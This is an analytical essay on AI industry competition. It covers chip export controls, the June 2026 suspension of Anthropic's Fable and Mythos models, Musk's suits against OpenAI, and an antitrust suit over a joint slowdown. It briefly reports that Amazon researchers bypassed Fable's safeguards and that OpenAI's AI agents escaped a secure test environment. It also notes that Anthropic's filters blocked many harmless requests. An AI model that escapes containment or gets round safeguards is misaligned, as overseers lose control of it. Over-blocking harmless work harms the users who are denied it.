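Developers train and run their models on specialized chips, many designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, and has changed the limits several times. A Chinese developer can use slower chips, rent computers in another country, or buy smuggled chips at a higher price.

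Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could train a model in 90 days on 10,000 of the best chips, but can only buy chips that are half as fast for the same price, $20,000 each. It can buy 20,000 of them, which adds $200 million to its costs, or buy 10,000, train for 180 days and release the model three months late. The delay could easily lose it more than $200 million, because newer models quickly take revenue from older ones.

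Slower chips also raise the cost of every answer a Chinese developer sells, so the controls raise marginal cost, which a testing law mostly doesn't. American developers bear none of this cost. They may pay less for chips, because Chinese companies can't bid for them. These developers would profit from any rise in the market price, like the heater company with its valve.

But Anthropic can't easily collect that profit. It doesn't allow customers in China to use its models, so higher prices there don't benefit it. Elsewhere, any hosting company with access to the best chips can run a Chinese open-weight model, and the controls don't raise that company's costs. The controls help Anthropic mainly by delaying or weakening the next Chinese model.

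### Anthropic's case and Nvidia's objection

In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for tighter chip controls on security grounds in the *Wall Street Journal*. Amodei regards powerful AI controlled by an authoritarian state as one of the technology's main dangers, and computing power is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can physically withhold. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) finds this position consistent with the company's safety mission but thinks it made Anthropic a participant in great-power competition.

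Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the best-known opponent of the controls. He has argued that they encourage Chinese companies to build their own chips. In 2025 he suggested that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should develop it. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". Nvidia loses sales whenever the government tightens the controls, so its financial interest in them is at least as direct as Anthropic's.

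Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, makes the commercial charge more bluntly in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He writes that Anthropic lobbied for controls on chips that its competitors rely on. The charge holds only for Chinese competitors, since American ones can still buy the chips. Anthropic has supply deals with Amazon, Google and AMD, but it also has one with Nvidia, so it still depends on the company it is arguing with.

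If chip controls hold back Chinese developers, OpenAI and Google gain too, without having to quarrel with a supplier. Dubach points out that Huang is one of two or three people who can directly affect how much computing power Anthropic gets. That makes the campaign look risky as a purely commercial strategy. But Anthropic may have more to gain than Google if Provos is right that Anthropic's real competition comes from cheap open-weight models. The controls can be justified on both security and commercial grounds, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't show which matters more to the company.

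Decker also says that Anthropic wants to restrict Americans' use of Chinese AI products, on the grounds that some Chinese companies have stolen its intellectual property. If that is a fair description, the proposal deserves more suspicion than chip controls do. A ban on use would stop American hosts from running the models, which chip controls allow, and would remove the cheapest alternative to Anthropic's products from its home market. To defend a ban on security grounds, its supporters would have to explain the danger of using a Chinese model in America, which is a different question from what the Chinese military might do with better chips.

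### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are close behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

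We can't tell from the three-month gap whether the export controls worked. That depends on where Chinese developers would be if they could buy any chip they wanted. They might be level with the Americans, ahead of them, or still three months behind for other reasons.

In Raschka's own comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can pay for. Money, talent and the decision to publish a model at all evidently matter a good deal, as well as access to chips.

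Copying also narrows the gap. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs distill its models. A Chinese developer that copies successfully needs less computing power to catch up, so the controls could be raising its costs even if the measured gap stays small. Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. The chip shortage may also have pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

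Comparing Chinese developers with one another would provide better evidence. If those that stockpiled advanced chips before a rule change kept pace with American models while the others fell behind, the controls would be the likely cause of the difference.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

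Officials were already uneasy about an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts press reports that the government had approved 111 organizations to use it and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with controls over one such company. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the company's access without needing a threat.

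On June 11 Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. According to Sacks, whose account is summarized in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and officials reluctantly issued the order. Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

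Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also reports a different account from Anthropic's side. In this account, the company had notified the government several times about the planned release, and nobody had objected. Then at 1 p.m. on June 12, an official called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without saying what the threat was. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that if Anthropic had taken the report seriously, "this would have never happened".

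Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model in any country, including the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities, so it had shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

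In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the finding too narrow to justify recalling the model, since other public models could do the same things. It repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases under a fair process set by statute. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

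The legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

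Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to. He said the government had assessed the models' risks itself, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but talks stalled two days later. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable's users regained access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

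### Amazon's part

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Accounts of what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did with their finding rely on unnamed sources. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic first. Jassy then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call scheduled about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

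We don't know whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss the details. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

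Amazon had reasons to want Anthropic to do well and to do badly. It has invested about $13 billion in the company, which has promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to the Miami Herald. It also sells access to Anthropic's models, including Fable, and develops models that compete with them. The shutdown cost Amazon sales as a distributor and put its investment at risk, and any benefit to Amazon's own models was probably small by comparison. We can't tell from these interests why Jassy spoke to Bessent, though a company that finds a security flaw in a product it sells has an obvious reason to report it.

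Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it didn't name them or say what they wanted. Their identities would be better evidence of whether a rival sought the order than anything now known about Amazon. The evidence so far points more toward the government than a rival, since the National Security Agency wanted export controls before Amazon's report existed.

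### Who gained during the 18 days

OpenAI also delayed a general release, although it looks like the clear winner because its best public model stayed on sale while Anthropic's did not. On June 26, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI called this voluntary and said it should not become the long-term default. The general public got GPT-5.6 on July 9, eight days after Fable returned.

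OpenAI had at most a few weeks to win over Fable's customers, and for part of that time it couldn't offer most of them its best model. Many customers presumably fell back on Anthropic's older models. Still, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, a frontier version loses half its share of revenue in twelve weeks, and the 18-day interruption took up about a fifth of that time. It began when Fable had been on sale for only four days, just after Anthropic had filed to list its shares. Anthropic may therefore have lost a lot even if no single competitor gained much.

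Chinese and European developers may have gained a longer-lasting advantage. Foreign politicians quickly noticed that Washington had cut off access to a product their hospitals and companies were using. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned about depending on infrastructure that others can unplug. Customers who take that warning seriously have a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are downloaded. Such a shift would hurt OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic and work against the purpose of the chip controls.

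### Whether Anthropic's warnings made the order easier

Anthropic had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the public without strong safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. Decker quotes another official, who told Politico that a company can't say its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out of it.

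The warnings probably did help. Mayer Brown, which is skeptical of much of the order's legal reasoning, says the public record gave a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, and Anthropic had supplied a good part of that record. Its complaints about DeepSeek could help the government too. A user who sends Fable a question never sees the model's weights, which makes it hard to call the exchange an export. The Harvard essay suggests that Commerce might answer by pointing to distillation, since a rival that can copy a model by questioning it has in effect received the technology. (The essay doesn't find this persuasive.)

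The safeguards may also have made Anthropic easier to fault. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests as a margin for error, and it says the report concerned routine defensive work within that margin. If a developer had never blocked those requests, Amazon's researchers would have had nothing to get around. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, matched Fable's results. If Anthropic's account is right, the government punished it for failing to meet a standard that other companies had not set for themselves.

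But officials cared about the model's underlying capabilities as well as what this bypass produced. A bypass of a very capable model is more worrying than the same bypass of a weak one, because someone might extend it. The National Security Agency could also have learned what Mythos could do through the government's own access, rather than from Anthropic's warnings.

OpenAI's treatment offers a rough comparison. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 did not reach the critical level for cyber risk under its own safety policy, but officials still asked it to limit the release. More modest claims evidently didn't prevent government intervention. They may have led to gentler treatment, since OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order backed by criminal penalties after launch. Or OpenAI may have agreed more readily because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks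 earlier.

Many people suspected that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. A White House official and Sacks both denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard and whether any other developer had received such a letter.

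### Who has to follow the terms

To restore Fable, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passes to an older model. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which discloses that one of the people behind it sits on Amazon's board, describes user complaints that the restored model was worse at biology as well as coding. The filter made the product itself less useful, and at first only Anthropic had this disadvantage.

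Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, faster reports of misuse, staff for joint research and significant computing power. These promises go well beyond fixing one flaw, so the episode partly resembles rent extraction. But Anthropic says they build on nearly two years of earlier work with the government, and it may have been willing to make most of them anyway. In its June 30 post, Anthropic asked for the same rules to apply to all frontier developers, which would also have removed its own disadvantage.

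Competitors have since accepted similar terms. At a White House meeting in August, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others joined Anthropic in agreeing to a framework that lets the government review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review, which could slow the developer's research as well as its sales.

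In September, six companies signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole accord as nonbinding.

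| Terms | Who accepted or received them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement, June 12 | Anthropic | Binding until June 30 |
| New filter and cooperation with the government, June 30 | Anthropic | Voluntary after the controls ended |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI | Voluntary, at the government's request |
| Review before release, August | Several large developers | Voluntary |
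| Audits and internal controls, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nonbinding |

"Voluntary" may overstate how free the companies are. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked about OpenAI's permission to release GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary path. Anthropic's experience made that threat believable, and the government hasn't needed to carry it out against anyone else.

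The large developers now share most of the burden, so one of them can't easily use it to disadvantage another. Smaller developers have more reason to worry, because the administration hasn't published the August framework and previewed it mainly to large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a letter from more than 25 organizations on the left and right asking for its release. A startup can't prepare for a review whose thresholds it hasn't seen, and customers might prefer models the government has reviewed.

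The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. If the government held every leading American closed model for the full 30 days while Chinese developers kept releasing theirs as soon as they were ready, a three-month lead in public models would shrink to about two months.

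## Private lawsuits over safety promises and joint slowdowns

A lawsuit can raise a developer's costs even if no official or voter has taken a position. Anyone with a plausible claim can force the company to hand over documents, prepare its executives to testify and reassure its investors, and courts may take years to decide whether the claim has merit. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its founding promises. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four developers, alleging that they had agreed with each other to be more careful.

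### Musk's claims against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and left its board in February 2018, after a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) says in a court filing that he demanded most of the shares and the job of chief executive. Musk testified that his co-founders would not give him a fair share. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 without him. In March 2023 he incorporated a competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI), and in February 2024 he sued OpenAI in California state court.

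Musk withdrew that suit the day before a hearing on whether it could go ahead, and gave no reason. Two months later he filed a broader one in federal court, which grew to 26 claims, including fraud, false advertising, antitrust violations and racketeering. His central claim was that he had given $38 million to a charity that promised to develop AI safely and share its research, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business for private gain.

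Musk also accused OpenAI of raising rivals' costs, alleging that it and Microsoft, its largest early investor, had made investors promise not to fund competitors such as xAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused him a preliminary injunction in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her finding of "no direct evidence" that competitors had agreed on a boycott, and xAI admitted that it couldn't produce a statement from a single investor. She then put the antitrust claims on hold so that the charity claims could go first, as Miller (2025) reported in *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed*.

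In January 2026, Musk sought as a remedy that OpenAI's nonprofit pay him more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI (2026). Three weeks before the trial, he asked for nothing for himself and instead listed five orders he would seek in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026).

| Order Musk sought | Likely effect on OpenAI as a competitor |
|---|---|
| Keep to "safety-first AI development" and open research, with the court overseeing later releases, fundraising and deals | A possible court fight over each new model, and research that rivals could read |
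| Remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as company officers | Loss of its leaders |
| Make Altman and Brockman give their shares to the charity | Little direct effect |
| Return other improper gains to the charity, including Microsoft's | Investors lose money and may not come back |
| Undo the restructuring of October 2025 | Harder to raise money and to pay staff in ordinary shares |

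The April list sounds more public-spirited than the January one, and it would have done OpenAI more harm as a competitor. OpenAI would have paid a money judgment once, while court supervision would have added expense and delay to every new model for as long as the order lasted. But a donor who only wanted the promise kept would have asked for much the same supervision, so we can't tell from the list whether Musk was acting as a donor or as a competitor.

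Musk's behavior in 2025 is a little more revealing. In November 2024 he had tried to block an early version of the restructuring, partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved it. They reviewed the plan for over a year and approved a revised version. Musk did not try to stop that version before it closed or amend his complaint afterward, yet by April he was saying that reversing it was the most fundamental thing he wanted. OpenAI treats this as proof of bad faith, but his lawyers may have judged that a second request would fail like the first.

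### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The law gave him three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of a breach. OpenAI dated the breach to 2019 at the latest, when it set up its for-profit arm. Musk dated it to 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the cap on investors' profits. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it.

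So nobody has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters the jury had found that Musk sat on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor he couldn't beat. But the jurors found only that Musk sued too late, and did not say why he had waited. The judge had twice refused to dismiss the claims as too late, because the dates were in real dispute. A suit that gets that far is hard to call objectively baseless, so it probably would not count as a sham under the Supreme Court's test.

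Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). His lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

### What the fight cost before judgment

OpenAI countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business relationships. Its claims center on a letter of February 10, 2025, in which xAI and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI calls the offer a sham. It says that the letter came with no evidence of financing, that the price was a joke about a character in a science fiction novel, and that one of the named investors had committed only $5 million. OpenAI's board rejected the offer four days later, after paying advisers to study it.

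Advisers' fees matter little to a company of OpenAI's size. Its more serious complaint is that the dispute made investors nervous while it was raising money. If nervous investors demanded one extra percentage point of return on $40 billion, OpenAI would pay an extra $400 million a year, probably far more than it spent on lawyers. OpenAI's filing says the bid "may ultimately raise" the cost of capital and quotes commentators who thought it would, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

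The bid could also have raised the price of the restructuring. The for-profit side had to give the charity a fair return for what it was giving up, and a public offer of $97 billion made a low valuation harder to defend. If the charity received one more percentage point of a company worth $500 billion, the other shareholders would be $5 billion poorer. OpenAI counts this as harm, but the money would have gone to the charity whose mission OpenAI says it serves, so even an insincere bid might have helped the charity.

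Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead in August 2025. She thought Musk's publicity for the bid was too far removed from the litigation for the legal protection that covers lawsuits, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). The jury's verdict did not address the counterclaims.

The lawsuit by Musk, whose company xAI is a rival, raised OpenAI's costs, though mostly by a fixed amount. A gain for xAI is much harder to find. OpenAI completed its restructuring and was worth about $800 billion by the time of the trial. Musk could not have brought his charity claim without the founding promise. But that promise covered ownership and openness as well as safety, and the money at stake came mainly from the ownership part.

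### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

During 2025, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that were not part of the case but had criticized the company, including Encode and a small watchdog called the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home in the evening. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode had sponsored and that legislators were considering at the time. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

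OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that it was fair to ask who was funding organizations that sided with a competitor in court. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation accounts well for the questions about money, since OpenAI believed that Musk was running a coordinated campaign, and evidence that he had paid for friendly briefs would have helped show that. But it is a poor explanation for the questions about SB 53, because messages to legislators about a safety bill would be weak evidence of when Musk learned of a breach or whether his bid was real. A narrower request for funding records and contacts with Musk would have served the stated purpose.

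Such a request also burdens a small group more than a large one. Fifty hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour comes to $30,000, which is negligible for OpenAI but a significant expense for a nonprofit with a handful of employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the subpoena had also made it nearly impossible to buy insurance. The nonprofits don't sell AI, so this wasn't strictly an attempt to raise rivals' costs. But they make much of the public case for safety rules (they are the Baptists in Yandle's story), and making their work more expensive could affect the rules as much as lobbying does.

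### Antitrust suits as a weapon

In *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (1985), William Baumol and Janusz Ordover described how a company that is losing customers to a better competitor can ask a court for protection by calling the competitor's success an abuse. They thought American antitrust law encouraged this because a winning plaintiff collects three times its losses, and the standards are so vague that even a well-behaved defendant can't be sure of winning. The threat of a suit may be enough to make an efficient company compete less hard.

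Another suggested way to judge a joint venture between competitors is to look at who complains. When General Motors and Toyota planned to build cars together in the early 1980s, Chrysler tried to stop them. If the venture had been a scheme to raise car prices, Chrysler could have raised its own prices too and should have welcomed it. Its opposition suggested that it expected the venture to produce cheaper or better cars.

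Much of this fits Musk. He owns a competitor, he would gain from OpenAI's troubles whether or not consumers did, and OpenAI had to pay for a trial even though it won. But the claims that reached the jury came from charity law, which doesn't triple damages. Charity law also guards against plaintiffs with mixed motives by leaving most enforcement to attorneys general. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed some of Musk's claims early on because he had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

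A different suit fits the theory better. In August 2025 two of Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas for billions of dollars, arguing that the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots. A judge let the case proceed that November without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that SpaceXAI has since settled with Apple and is still suing OpenAI.

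Even there, Baumol and Ordover's test is not much help. It works when two companies are accused of planning to raise prices together, because other sellers would welcome higher prices. Musk's companies instead say that the Apple deal kept them from reaching customers. They had reason to complain whether the deal was exclusionary or simply gave iPhone owners a chatbot they liked, because either would hurt them.

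xAI brought a third case, which accused OpenAI of poaching engineers to get at trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in August. Three suits against one competitor look like a campaign, but their records differ. One failed on its timing, one failed for lack of facts, and one is still alive.

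### The subscribers' suit

On September 12, 2026 Amodei published an essay that urged AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. They say the companies made an illegal agreement that would leave subscribers with less for their money. (Musk and Altman, fresh from opposite sides of one courtroom, were now accused of conspiring with each other.)

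*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that most of the evidence in the complaint is the public exchange of September 12. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

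The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves on the pace of AI development. They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

The companies' best defense may be that they never agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to plead facts that point to an actual agreement, because competitors often act alike for their own reasons. Four executives said that a slowdown would be good, but that isn't a plan with dates or limits. Amodei's request for government permission also suggests that he thought the real discussions hadn't begun. But an agreement can be public, and a public proposal followed by three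 public acceptances on one day is more evidence than most conspiracy plaintiffs start with.

The companies can also argue that nobody was harmed. Subscribers would have to show that a slowdown happened, that the agreement caused it, and that it made their subscriptions worth less. Causation could be hard to prove because developers have their own reasons to stop. In late September, for example, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. The July statement has a separate defense because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects asking a government to act.

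Safety is a weak legal defense for an agreement between competitors. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument, reasoning that Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make exceptions. Developers would have a stronger defense if they argued that a safety agreement makes their market work better, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust.

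No ruling in the case had been reported by early December, and the court would still have to approve the class.

### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

A developer that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't. Safety advocates want a joint slowdown to avoid this loss, but a cartel would also want one because it removes the pressure to improve.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each skip a $1 billion training run and release their next model three months late. If A does this alone, it saves the $1 billion but loses $4 billion in profit on sales, $3 billion of which goes to B. If both do it, customers have no better alternative, and each developer loses only $0.5 billion in profit on sales. The figures are invented, and the table shows each developer's overall change in profit.

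| Who slows down | Developer A ($ billion) | Developer B ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −3 | +3 |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Both companies would profit from slowing down together even if neither cared about safety. If both did care, each might value every three-month delay, its own or the other's, at $1 billion in avoided accidents. A company that slowed down alone would still be $2 billion worse off, so it would keep racing. If both slowed down, each would be $2.5 billion better off, so companies that care about safety would also sign the agreement.

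This helps answer President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation and asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." One answer is that a restraint does not necessarily hurt any company if it applies to all of them.

By contrast, if 50 million subscribers would have valued the new model at $5 a month more than the old one, a three-month delay would cost them $750 million. The delay would still benefit the public overall if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion accident by more than 0.75 percentage points. But people who have never used a chatbot would share in that benefit, and an antitrust court would count only the subscribers' loss. If the subscribers won, the companies would owe them three times that loss, or $2.25 billion.

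A joint slowdown would delay improvement in AI, which is closely related to raising prices, the usual aim of a cartel. Zhang and colleagues measured a 70 percent yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices. At that rate, a three-month halt in all progress would leave buyers paying about 35 percent more for a given quality than they otherwise would have.

A joint slowdown would not stop all progress, though, because developers outside the agreement would continue. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so it might catch up if the leading American developers paused for three months. That would limit both the profit from a cartel and the safety benefit of the pause.

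A joint slowdown also needs policing. Either developer in the example could make $3 billion by breaking the agreement, so each would want to know how much computing power the other was using and when it planned to release. Cartel members need the same kind of information. An outside auditor could instead check both companies and tell each only whether the other had complied.

A joint slowdown that delays every company equally preserves the leader's advantage, while one that caps capability lets the others catch up. In March 2023, days after incorporating xAI, Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI later called this an attempt to stall it while others caught up. The timing looks suspicious, but many researchers with no commercial stake also signed the letter.

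Past antitrust cases against carmakers give some reason to side with the subscribers. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing, along with Daimler, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements held back safer technology. An agreement to slow AI development would be meant to promote safety, but companies that agree on how fast to go could also agree on how little to spend on safety.

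Baumol and Ordover's warning mostly doesn't apply here. Subscribers don't compete with Anthropic or OpenAI and gain nothing if the companies become less efficient. They are the people antitrust law is supposed to protect. Smaller developers, who could pick up customers from a slower Anthropic or OpenAI, are not among the plaintiffs. Baumol and Ordover would expect that if the agreement restricted competition, though a sincere safety agreement would please smaller developers just as much. Baumol and Ordover's worry about triple damages does apply, because lawyers paid a share of the winnings can profit from a settlement even when the case is weak. Fear of such suits could deter useful cooperation that no court would have condemned.

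### Exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that the government should mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain kinds of conversation. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

The subscribers' suit is the best argument for an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue them, but that assurance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Only Congress can take away their right to sue, and it has done so before for limited purposes. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense for agreements made under government supervision, and a 2015 law lets them share information about cyberattacks. Because the government sits in on agreements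 under the Defense Production Act, it can stop a conversation that turns from safety to prices.

Opponents doubt that an exemption would stay narrow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history, because they could use it to collude. The theory of raising rivals' costs points to another risk, that four leaders allowed to agree on safety standards could choose standards a fifth company can't afford.

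Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November 2026, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They probably know more about collusion than about how dangerous the next model will be, so their answer carries more weight on whether safety talks are already legal than on whether the industry needs to slow down. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct, and it may be enough for companies that only want to share information about dangerous behavior in their models.

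The plaintiffs want each company to remain accountable for its own decisions and Congress to set any common limit. Companies would face no antitrust risk for obeying a law that slowed everyone down, and legislators would have to defend it in public. But passing such a law takes time. Congress has been debating AI since 2023, which won't reassure a developer that thinks the danger is a year away. Trump didn't want a slowdown at all.

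Much of the disagreement comes from treating very different conversations as one. A rough division might look like this.

| What competitors would agree on | Risk to competition | What it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about dangerous behavior or security flaws | Low | Guidance |
| Using common tests and outside auditors | Moderate, mainly for smaller developers | Guidance, and a process that smaller developers can join |
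| Not training beyond some limit until models pass a test | High | A law, or an exemption with government supervision |
| Release dates for ordinary products, or prices | Very high | Neither, because it has no safety purpose |

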